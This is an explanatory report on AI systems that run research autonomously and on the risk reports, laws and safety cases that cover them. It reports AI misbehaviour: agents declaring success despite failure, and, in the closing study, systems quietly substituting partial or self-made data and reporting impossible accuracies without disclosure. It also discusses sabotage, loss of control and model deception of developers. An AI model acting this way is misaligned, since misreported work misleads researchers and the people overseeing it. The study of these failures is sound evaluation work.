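# Risk reports for AI systems that carry out research on their own

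## How AI scientists work and what a risk report on them is

An AI scientist is a system of language models and tools that carries a research project from an idea to a written result. The language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, write the prose and the code. The tools let them search the literature, execute the code and, in some laboratories, operate instruments. A run is one complete attempt at a project, and a trace is the stored record of a run, including its plans, tool calls, code, intermediate results and discarded attempts. In a risk report, the builder or operator of an AI system states what could go wrong, what did go wrong, which safeguards exist and how much risk remains.

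Much of the checking in ordinary research happens informally, while people do the work. A supervisor talks a student out of a dull question, or a colleague notices that a graph looks too good. When software does the work, those checks are lost unless somebody deliberately adds them back, so a report on an AI scientist has to go through the run and show which of these checks were made.

### From robot scientists to language models

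*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) begins the history with DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. In the 2000s King and his colleagues built Adam, a "robot scientist" for yeast genetics. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Its successor, Eve, searched for drug candidates. Language models then widened the range of work such systems could attempt. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several university groups released The AI Scientist, which wrote complete papers on machine learning. A second version followed in 2025, and Sakana AI says it wrote the first fully AI-generated paper to pass human peer review. *Towards end-to-end automation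 of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in March, describes this line of work.

People use the term "AI scientist" loosely. King does not apply it to every language model that writes a research paper, because he also requires the system to revise its hypotheses in light of its results. Developers tend to apply the term more broadly.

### One run, stage by stage

*A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) divides the process into six stages, while *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into four. The system that Lu and colleagues describe is convenient to follow because they give its settings in detail. It does only computational experiments.

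A run begins when a user supplies a field of research. In one mode, the user also supplies a code template, a small working experiment to build on. In the template-free mode, a written topic is enough. The system then produces a collection of ideas. In the template mode, each idea has a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan and the system's own scores from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. In a university, a supervisor would do this scoring and would also ask whether anyone should pursue the question at all, which none of the three scores covers.

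The literature search checks whether an idea is new. The system queries Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that are too similar to existing work. Researchers used to rely on a specialist who had read the field's literature and could recognise an old idea under a new name, which a search for similar texts can miss.

Planning turns the surviving idea into experiments. The template version lists up to five, with two hours of computing time for each. The template-free version first gets a basic prototype running, then tunes its settings until the results are stable on at least two datasets. Next it runs the main experiments, followed by ablations, which remove or vary parts of the method to show what each contributes. The main experiments and the ablations stop when the computing budget runs out, even if the question is still unanswered. At this stage,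 a colleague would once have asked whether the experiment could answer the question, and in fields with hazards or human subjects a committee had to approve it.

The execution stage takes in the plan and produces numbers, graphs and a log. The template-free system explores a tree of attempts, and for each one it writes a script and immediately runs it. If the script crashes, the system labels the attempt "buggy" and may return to repair it. If the script runs, a model that can read images checks the graphs for missing legends or misleading displays, and the system labels attempts that pass "non-buggy". A language model then picks the most promising attempt, and the next round of experiments builds on it. People used to read the code at this stage. "Non-buggy" means only that the script ran and the graphs looked right. Another model comments on the code, but Lu and colleagues still list incorrect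 implementations of the main idea among the common failures.

In a laboratory, execution means sending instructions to machines. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reported in November on AutoDNA, a molecular biology platform at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its builders describe each instrument to the language models in plain words and through a uniform code interface. A scheduler checks the programs, tracks the state of the instruments and allocates them to tasks. In one demonstration, AutoDNA wrote digital data into DNA and read it back correctly, using 11,382 hardware operations. Nobody could sensibly approve each operation, so a person has to check the work before the sequence starts or after it ends.

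Analysis turns results into findings. The system keeps notes in the style of a laboratory journal. *The AI Scientist* (2024) explains that in the original version, these notes and the saved figures supply everything the write-up needs. A mistake in a note can therefore pass straight into the paper, whereas a human analyst who found a number odd would normally go back to the raw data.

In the writing stage, the system fills in a blank conference template section by section from its notes and graphs. It adds citations over up to 20 rounds of searching and writes a justification for each. Co-authors used to catch errors in drafts because they remembered what they had done and could object to a sentence that overstated it. Lu and colleagues report inaccurate citations in the system's papers, as well as figures that appear in both the main text and the appendix.

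The last component is the AI reviewer, a language model that scores the paper. In this system, five automated reviews feed into a final pass that accepts or rejects the paper. Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on conference papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%, the same as that of human reviewers in a 2021 experiment. However, the AI reviewer accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected, while the human reviewers accepted only 17% of such papers. It also rejected 17% of the papers it should have accepted, compared with 52% for the human reviewers. The two groups judged different sets of papers, so the comparison is rough, but the AI reviewer looks much weaker at filtering out bad work.

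In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), which describes language-model agents doing laboratory physics, the final reviewers received the manuscript but not the source code or raw data. Human referees often work under the same limit. This limit was tolerable because at least one author had looked at the data.

### Degrees of autonomy

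AI scientists vary greatly in how much of this work they do unattended. With an assistant, a person starts a task, such as a literature search or a data analysis, and judges the result. A system with approval points runs the project by itself but stops at certain steps until a person allows it to continue. An end-to-end system goes from the question to the paper without stopping.

Wei and colleagues put one of these boundaries in mathematical terms. Their "automated research assistant" receives a goal and a set of tools and picks a finite sequence of actions, after which control returns to the scientist. Their "autonomous scientific partner" has no such end point. It follows a policy, a rule for choosing the next action, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

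$$I_0 + \gamma I_1 + \gamma^2 I_2 + \dots$$

Here $I_t$ is the information that the system's action at step $t$ yields about the hypotheses it holds at that step. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later gains count for less. The formula describes an ideal, but it allows the system to change its hypotheses as it goes, which matters in practice because someone who approved the first hypothesis has not approved the later ones.

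Real systems are harder to classify than the definitions suggest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Agent Laboratory, from the chip company AMD and Johns Hopkins University, as a co-pilot that complements people's ideas, yet it can also produce a whole research report by itself for about $2.33 in computing costs. The same survey calls human oversight essential because automated evaluators score the work higher than human reviewers do.

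The quantum-spin laboratory is hard to classify for another reason. Each decision point in its runs ended in an explicit verdict with written reasons, but agents gave the verdicts. These records are a useful trace, but the decision points don't count as approval points because an approval point needs a person who can refuse.

### What "without humans" leaves to humans

The University of British Columbia, one of the institutions behind the *Nature* paper, claimed in its announcement, *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), that an AI scientist can now carry out research "all without the assistance of humans". Lu and colleagues describe the test behind this claim in more detail. People chose a workshop at a machine-learning conference, obtained the organisers' consent and gave the system the workshop's theme. They selected the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. They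 picked three manuscripts for submission after checking that the idea fitted the theme, that the code ran and did what the idea required, and that the formatting was correct. Nobody altered the text or code of the papers. One of the three received an average reviewer score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance at the workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions. The team withdrew it because they had decided in advance to withdraw every submission, and judged that none of the three would have met the standard of the main conference.

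Lu and colleagues defend the filtering by arguing that the same papers would have appeared without it, only among others and at greater total cost. That defense seems right if the question is whether the system can produce such a paper. But an operator who wants to estimate risk needs to know how often the system does so, which the defense doesn't address.

Other claims of full autonomy also leave part of the work to people. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) describes a discovery cycle "without human intervention", but the cycle starts from a problem that a human expert has set. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that three out of four papers by Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute, got past conference reviewers, with "varying levels of human input". In practice, "full autonomy" usually describes the middle of a run. People still choose the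 goal and the tools beforehand and decide afterwards which outputs to publish.

The gap is plainer in laboratory science. The systems that Wei and colleagues count as autonomous partners include the Virtual Lab, which designed small antibodies against the COVID-19 virus; Google's AI co-scientist, which proposed new uses for existing drugs; and Robin, which found a candidate treatment for an eye disease. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) examined these three results in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* and noted that people had chosen the problem and carried out the physical experiments in every case. As of July 2026, they knew of no verified case in which a system had made a new discovery and confirmed it by experiment entirely on its own.

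### What the systems do in late 2026

IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现* reports that in an October 2026 chemistry project, Google and Molecule.one paired the language model Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, Molecule.one's platform for automated chemistry, and asked the combined system to propose its own research idea. They gave it little guidance: it was to look for valuable reagents that make new reactions possible and keep the whole procedure in one vessel. Within three days, the system proposed joining two common building blocks by removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule, and wrote a detailed protocol.

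Maria then planned 384 experiments in half an hour. Chemists changed the plan before the robots started. The first round almost entirely failed. The chemists examined the products and found that nearly all the experiments used two starting materials that react badly with each other, which neither they nor the system had foreseen. One experiment without that pair had worked. The chemists ran some confirming experiments themselves and told the system to replace the faulty materials. After that, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, as did six of seven in a final test. The researchers also found that the system had misread papers it cited.

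These results come from the companies' own preprint, and outsiders have yet to test them. If they are accurate, the system supplied the idea and much of the labour, while people made the diagnosis that rescued the project. Zitnik (2026) had written in August, in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, that the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis was "still often anecdotal". Each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative, and she would leave the choice of experiments to scientists. One good month of chemistry does not overturn that judgement, though it is a more impressive example than earlier ones.

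### Three documents called a risk report

Research teams, AI companies and legislators all use the term "risk report", or something close to it, for rather different things.

A research team may publish an account of the failures in its own AI scientist. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* is effectively a risk report, though it isn't called one. It describes four research ideas that a team gave to its agents. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and one became a published paper. The team sorted what went wrong into six recurring types, including a tendency to drift from the planned implementation under pressure and to declare success despite obvious failure. It also released its prompts and outputs. Another such account is *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, which *rTaste* (2026), a study of research judgement in AI agents, cites as a 2026 journal article. Reports of this kind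 are voluntary and deal mostly with bad science.

A company-wide report on catastrophic risk has a much broader scope, and would hardly cover a problem like a fabricated citation in a workshop paper. In it, a developer of general-purpose models assesses whether any of them, including those only its staff use, could contribute to mass casualties or escape human control, and argues that its safeguards keep the remaining risk acceptable. The developer treats research ability as one of several sources of danger, mainly because a model that can do research might help build its successors.

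A report required by law may contain much of the same information, but a legislature decides who must write it, when, and for which authority. California and the European Union both impose such reporting duties on developers of the most capable models.

All three differ from a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, test results and safeguards. A system card covers one model at the time of its release. A company-wide report can span several models and also judges the risk that remains. A legal report is required by statute, though a developer may use a system card to meet part of the requirement. A research team's account differs even more, because it can cover a system built from several models. The template-free AI Scientist used at least four, three from OpenAI for ideas, criticism and review and one from Anthropic to write code,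 and had no system card of its own. Failures that arise from how the models work together, such as when one model writes up an error in another's notes as a finding, are failures of the assembled system. A university group that assembles such a system without training any of the models will usually fall outside both the company reports and the statutes, so its own voluntary account may be the only risk report on the system.

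## What a risk report has to contain and who must write one

A university group that chooses to write a risk report has no prescribed form to follow, but it can borrow from existing formats. Section 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, lists what its own reports must cover. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes a "Model Report" and is part of a Code of Practice that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the online archive AGORA, reproduces a Californian statute that requires a transparency report on each new frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with a very large amount of computing. The statute also requires separate reporting on internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. A much older format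 is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

| | What it covers | When it is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company Risk Report | All public models and the riskier internal ones | Every three to six months | The public, with redactions |
| EU Model Report | One model in its various versions | By release on the EU market, with later updates | The EU's AI Office |
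| Californian transparency report | One new or substantially modified frontier model | By release | The public |
| Safety case | One system in one stated setting | From early development until retirement | Whoever decides to accept the risk |

These requirements were written with large models or nuclear plants in mind. A risk report for an AI scientist needs most of the same parts, but with different emphasis.

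### Scope, date and system

Every report needs a cutoff date for the information it considers. Anthropic calls this the coverage date and allows itself at most 30 days between that date and publication. The report covers every model publicly available on the coverage date. It also covers internal models that the company has found to pose much greater risks than those in an earlier report, either from automated research or from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically.

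A date matters even more for an AI scientist because its parts change separately. A group might test its system in March and replace the model that writes the code in April. If the report doesn't include a date and a list of model versions, someone reading it in June will assume the March results describe the current system.

A report tied to a product's release can also come too late, because a company could run an AI scientist on an unreleased model for months and finish the research before the report is due. SB 53 addresses this by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The public does not see these summaries, which the act exempts from public-records requests. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30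 days of determining that an internal model poses much greater risks than any it has already analysed in public, but it could make that determination some time after staff begin using the model.

The next part of the report describes the system itself. The European Commission's chapter applies to models, not to the systems people build from them, but developers who sign the Code accept that their assessments should cover the surrounding software and the computing power available while the model runs. They also agree to update the Model Report if new tools or extra computing power materially change what the model can do. Californian law requires much less here. Its basic transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, so a reader may not learn from it whether the model can send instructions to a laboratory robot.

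For an AI scientist, the description of the system should probably be the longest part of the report. It should name the model that does each job and list every tool, along with what that tool can change outside the run. It should also list the accounts and passwords the system holds, the points where it needs approval, and its budget in time, money and attempts. Two systems built on the same model can pose very different risks if one can only read papers and the other can order chemicals.

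The computing budget is easy to overlook. If experiments stop only when it runs out, as in the template-free AI Scientist, a larger budget gives more chances of a result that looks good by luck. Tests on a small budget may therefore miss failures that appear on a large one. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet both the Californian and the European rules, staff treat a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, partly because better software around a model can increase what it can do.

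### The harms considered

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply terms from safety engineering to this part of the report. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause that harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. If an AI scientist has permission to write to the raw data folder, that permission is a hazard. Overwriting the data would be a hazardous event, and the risk depends on how often that would happen and how much the group would lose.

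The laws and company policies deal only with very severe harm. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

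Companies draw up their own lists of risks to cover. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has sections on sabotage by AI models, automated research and development, and known and novel chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

Most AI systems that do research are much more likely to fabricate a dataset than to help create a weapon, so a group that copied a large developer's list of risks would leave out the failures its own system is most prone to.

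Feakins and colleagues raise another weakness of sorting harms by severity. They ask whether a misspecified goal becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who would decide. In an AI scientist, the same defect, such as optimising the wrong quantity, might spoil a workshop paper this month and a toxicity study next month. It makes more sense for a builder to list the defect once and then ask what it could do in each field where people will use the system.

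The report should also explain how the team chose the list, as Anthropic requires of its own reports. Otherwise a reader who finds nothing about, say, hazardous chemistry can't tell whether the team investigated and dismissed it or never thought of it.

### Evidence and the number of runs

The European rules on evidence are the most demanding of the four. Developers who follow the European Commission's chapter must supply the results of every evaluation relevant to the model's systemic risks. They must explain how they ran and scored each one, how hard they tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and how the scores compare with human scores, where a comparison exists. They must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which prevents them from picking the examples that look best. Under SB 53, a large developer needs to publish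 only a summary of its assessments and their results.

Both sets of rules allow a common omission, in which authors report that they observed no fabrication but don't say how many runs they examined.

Suppose a team checks 18 runs and finds no fabrication in any of them. Let $p$ be the probability that a run contains fabrication. If the runs are independent, the probability that all 18 are clean is $(1-p)^{18}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

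$$(1-p)^{18} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/18} \approx 0.153$$

A system that fabricates something in about 15% of its runs would still produce 18 clean runs one time in twenty. So the team can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 15%. An operator planning 1,000 runs would have to allow for as many as 150 with fabricated material.

More clean runs lower the bound slowly. It is 45% after 5 clean runs, and getting it below 5% takes 59, while getting it below 1% takes 299. An official who reads the five random outputs in a European sample and finds nothing wrong can therefore rule out only problem rates above about 45%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and given these numbers it usually should.

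The calculation is also favorable to the team because it assumes that the checkers catch every fabrication. If they catch only half, the upper bound on the true rate doubles to about 31%. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but 18 runs that share a template and a dataset may all be clean for the same reason. Discarding some runs before counting would be the worst mistake. A failure rate calculated from hand-picked papers, like the three that Lu and colleagues submitted, would reflect people's choice of papers as well as the system's performance.

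A report can avoid most of this trouble by giving the number of runs started, finished, discarded and checked, along with the method of checking.

### Safeguards and incidents

To judge the risk, a reader needs to know how well the safeguards work, as well as what the builder intended. Anthropic's policy requires its reports to discuss how effective each safeguard is. It also commits the company either to keep its practices in line with what a report describes or to disclose noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. Without that commitment, a company could quietly drop a safeguard while readers of its published report still believed it was in place.

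Under the European approach, a report must also describe the limitations of each safeguard. One limitation given in the European Commission's chapter is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to detect. Developers must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a model whose abilities they have drawn out as fully as they can. The difference shows how much of the claimed safety depends on the safeguards.

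A risk report for an AI scientist should include the test results for its safeguards. Lu and colleagues' AI reviewer, for example, accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected. A builder could truthfully write that such a reviewer screens every paper before release, but readers would trust the safeguard far less if they knew its error rate. Likewise, if the person at an approval point has approved all of the last 400 requests, the report should give that number, and preferably also how often the person caught faults planted as a test.

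Incidents show what got past the safeguards in practice. Under the Code, a developer that learns of its model's involvement in a serious incident must report it to the AI Office within a fixed time:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights law.

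Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. The developer must also send a final report, with an analysis of the root cause, within 60 days of the resolution.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition of an incident is narrower than Europe's. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and loss of control, but only if somebody dies or is hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an AI scientist broke into another organisation's server and hurt nobody, the developer of its model might have to report the breach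 within five days in Europe, but might have nothing to report in California unless the model had also deceived it.

Anthropic's list of what a risk report contains has no separate item for incidents. A serious incident would presumably appear under "additional relevant factors", the entry for anything else that matters to the analysis, but readers have to trust the company to include it there.

AI scientists will mostly produce smaller events, such as an invented measurement that a co-author noticed in time. The Code calls an event that could have become a serious incident a near miss, and developers include any relevant pattern of near misses in their incident reports. A research group can use the same idea with a lower threshold. Feakins and colleagues recommend a hazard log, the running list that safety engineers keep of hazards and the actions meant to reduce them. The log depends on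 the traces, and the group has to decide what to store before the first run because, as the Code's drafters point out, the information that explains an incident may be lost or overwritten before anyone notices the harm.

### The judgement of remaining risk

A risk report has to cover the evidence, the safeguards, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some reports leave out the last part, so readers get test scores but no conclusion they can dispute.

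Anthropic commits to giving a judgement on each threat and on overall risk, and to explaining whether the benefits justify that risk. It distinguishes absolute risk from marginal risk, which is the extra danger its models add when other companies' models already exist. A company can nearly always make its marginal risk look small by pointing to its competitors. Anthropic's policy therefore requires approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when the argument that marginal risk is small plays a major role in a decision to proceed. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report.

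In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risks from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk", but the summary gives all four levels in words. Two readers could both accept "very low" while assuming probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

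The section on sabotage is more informative because it ties likelihood to working conditions. The company would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. It would consider sabotage highly plausible if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight. Using an AI scientist moves an organisation from the first situation towards the second, so a judgement made for an assistant doesn't carry over to an end-to-end system built on the same model.

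In European Model Reports, developers must similarly justify why the risk is acceptable, describe their safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. This may be the most useful requirement for a small group to adopt. The group could write, for example, that it accepts unattended overnight runs only while the system has no internet access and a person reruns the analysis before publication. Anyone in the group would then know which changes require a new report.

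#### Safety cases

A safety case shows the reasoning behind such a judgement. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and aviation, the car industry and healthcare later adopted it. Engineers begin with a claim, such as "this plant can operate safely at this site". They break it into smaller claims, support each with evidence, and give an argument for why that evidence is good enough. They often draw the structure as a diagram so that a critic can point to any step that fails.

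The argument is the part most often missing. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a published template for AI in which evidence alone supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Evidence alone is not enough. The 18 clean runs, for example, are evidence that a system will not fabricate data next year, but somebody still has to argue that next year's projects will resemble the ones tested, that the checkers would have noticed fabrication, and that a fabrication rate of up to 15% is tolerable. The claim looks much weaker with these steps written out than it does when the report says only that no fabrication was observed.

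Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that developers tend to build safety cases for AI at the end, from tests on a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". By that reasoning, a safety case for an AI scientist would begin before the first run, with decisions about which tools to leave out and which steps need a person.

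Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection by Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", where a document is written only to approve a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. That answers the objection when developers follow good practice, but it is less convincing for a company racing to release a model, because a writer whose job is to argue that a system is safe has a motive to stop looking for evidence of risk once the argument seems complete.

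Engineers also have to decide when to stop reducing a risk. In Britain, they reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the person responsible can accept the remaining risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues think this principle also helps in assessing the risk of an existential catastrophe, whose severity would otherwise seem infinite however small its probability.

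In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should make safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Developers would then argue for a model's safety during development rather than after the product is finished, which is roughly what Feakins and colleagues want. OpenAI's governance framework does not include this step, but it does allow continued development to be approved when the remaining risk is acceptable. It also says that the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless further safeguards bring that risk down.

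### External review

Without external review, the people who built a system evaluate their own work, and even if they are honest, they may miss an assumption they all share.

Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers receive an almost unredacted report within a week of the board and the trust. The company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning holds and whether the redactions are reasonable, and they say where they disagree and how the company could reduce the risk. They need experience with evaluations of dangerous abilities and with the ways such evaluations can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewers.

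This review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Otherwise, the company does not have to seek a review unless the trust asks for one under a power it gained in April 2026. In February, Anthropic judged its best model to be far from fully automating research, and on that judgement these conditions would not have required a review. The policy describes external review as an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for it yet.

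Other developers have more freedom to decide whether to use outside experts. OpenAI says it "may" seek them. Under the Code, a developer attaches any available reports from independent evaluators to its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows. If it used no such evaluators, it must justify that, so the AI Office at least knows there were none.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, a 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted transparency rules only require large developers to describe their approach to third-party assessment and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Illinois will require audits from 2028 under its own law, SB 315.

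A university group can't commission a review on this scale, but it can give the traces and the draft report to a colleague from another department and publish that person's disagreements alongside the report.

### Who is bound

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its drafters had learned from SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

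SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every frontier developer must publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers, whose revenue including affiliates was above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and report on internal use.

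The European threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led drafting of the European Commission's chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties. In 2025 they warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to update it or find other ways to identify the most advanced ones.

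The Code is a voluntary way to meet binding legal duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance by other appropriate methods. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information and recalling models, followed in August 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the safety chapter might also shape expectations outside Europe. OpenAI already uses one type of document as both its European Model Report and its Californian transparency report.

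New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, a year before the audits in Illinois begin. A policy written by a company binds only that company.

### An AI scientist on a rented model

A university group might rent a model over the internet, connect it to a literature database, a program that runs code and a laboratory robot, and let it work for a week. Such a group is not a frontier developer in California, because it has not trained a model. The university's revenue may well exceed $500 million, but the revenue test applies only to frontier developers. In Europe, the safety chapter does not apply to the group either, because it has built a system and has not supplied a general-purpose model. A start-up selling the same system would be in the same position.

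A start-up that fine-tunes another company's model is harder to classify. SB 53 counts the computing in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a broad reading, a few days of fine-tuning could therefore make the start-up a frontier developer if the original run was large enough. But the act's definition of a developer refers to the computing that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the start-up's own computing counts. This narrower reading seems more natural and fits the legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies. If a court preferred the broad reading, the start-up would have to produce the basic report and the incident reports, but not the risk summaries. A start-up controlled by a large company could have to produce those too, because the parent's revenue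 counts.

The supplier of the rented model may also have reporting duties, which cover part of the gap. Under the Code, the supplier must consider how people could foreseeably build its model into other systems, and must update its report if a material change in those uses undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. But it keeps records only of the integrations it knows about. It usually won't know about the robot, the shared notes through which one model passes an error to another, or the eleven failed runs before the published one.

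California's legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. That finding concerns companies that develop foundation models, so it would still leave out a group that only assembles a system from existing models.

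## Selective reporting and invented data in controlled tests

A group that writes the only risk report on its own system also decides which runs to examine. Outsiders can test the system by giving it their own task. If they know the right answer, or know that no honest answer exists, they can compare what the system wrote with what a careful researcher would have written.

Ordinary benchmarks, which are shared datasets with a fixed way of scoring, are poorly suited to testing whether an AI research system prefers easy benchmarks. Language models have read much of the internet, so a high score on a well-known benchmark may come from memory. A system may also pick a benchmark because it is famous rather than easy. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, avoided both problems by inventing a task. They gave it to Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2,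 the template-free version of The AI Scientist. Both systems ran on their default models, except that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the code for The AI Scientist v2 because Anthropic had deprecated the usual model.

### A task made of coloured shapes

Each example in the task is a row of symbols in four shapes and four colours, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". The rule combines several conditions, and a row must meet all of them to be accepted. One condition might be that the row has exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place, an even number of squares, or a triangle before the first diamond. The AI scientist has to devise a machine-learning method to predict the labels, and then write a paper about it.

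As in most machine-learning research, the data come in three parts. The method learns from the training set, and the researcher compares versions of it on the validation set. The test set is meant to be used once, at the end, to estimate how well the finished method would do on new examples.

Because Luo and colleagues wrote the rules themselves, they could make the task harder in small steps, corrupt a known share of the labels, or make two measures of success give conflicting results. They used these controls in four tests, one for each kind of failure.

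### Choosing the benchmark

The first test offered 20 versions of the task, ordered from easiest to hardest. Each step up made the rule more complex, added symbols or lengthened the rows. The systems could not see this order. They had to choose four datasets from a shuffled list of random five-letter names, each shown with a supposed best previous score that was higher for the easier datasets.

Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. Random picking would produce that set once in 4,845 runs. When Luo and colleagues removed the previous scores, the share was still 79.6%. Because the list was shuffled, this habit did not favour easy datasets. In a real project, though, somebody has usually put the familiar or convenient datasets at the top, so the system's results would reflect that person's preference.

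The AI Scientist v2, by contrast, favoured easy datasets when it could see previous scores. Luo and colleagues had it generate 1,000 research ideas with the scores shown and 1,000 without, and did not run the experiments. Only about a third of the ideas named specific datasets. Among those, the easiest of five difficulty levels accounted for 47.1% of choices when the system saw the scores and 18.0% when it did not. An even spread would give 20%.

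This is less clearly cheating. A system trying to beat earlier work should avoid datasets with high previous scores, because they leave little room for improvement. The instructions also told the systems to explain how their choice suited their algorithm's strengths, which encouraged a favourable choice, and gave them almost nothing else to judge the datasets by. A person given the same list might not choose any better. Even so, someone reading the finished paper would assume the systems had a scientific reason for choosing those four datasets.

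### Looking at the test data

Data leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches a method during development. To detect it, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the validation and test sets. In half the runs, they did the same to the training set. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would still disagree with every reversed label, so it would score 80% or 70% on the test set. A much higher score would mean the method had seen the test answers, or the system had not tested it on the data provided.

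In 20 runs of each system, the researchers found no peeking at the test answers, but both systems sometimes replaced the data. In one run, Agent Laboratory scored 71%, above the 70% ceiling, because it had used only part of the dataset. In another, it made its own dataset and recorded faster prototyping as the reason in its log. Neither run's paper mentioned the change in data.

The AI Scientist v2 used partial or self-made data in five of its 20 runs, and some of the resulting papers did not disclose where the data came from. It reported an accuracy of 100% in three of these runs, 97.5% in the fourth and 80.3% in the fifth. Reversed labels in the real test set make a perfect score impossible, but only someone who knew about them could tell. The 80.3% was so close to the highest achievable accuracy that even the testers would probably have missed the problem without the code.

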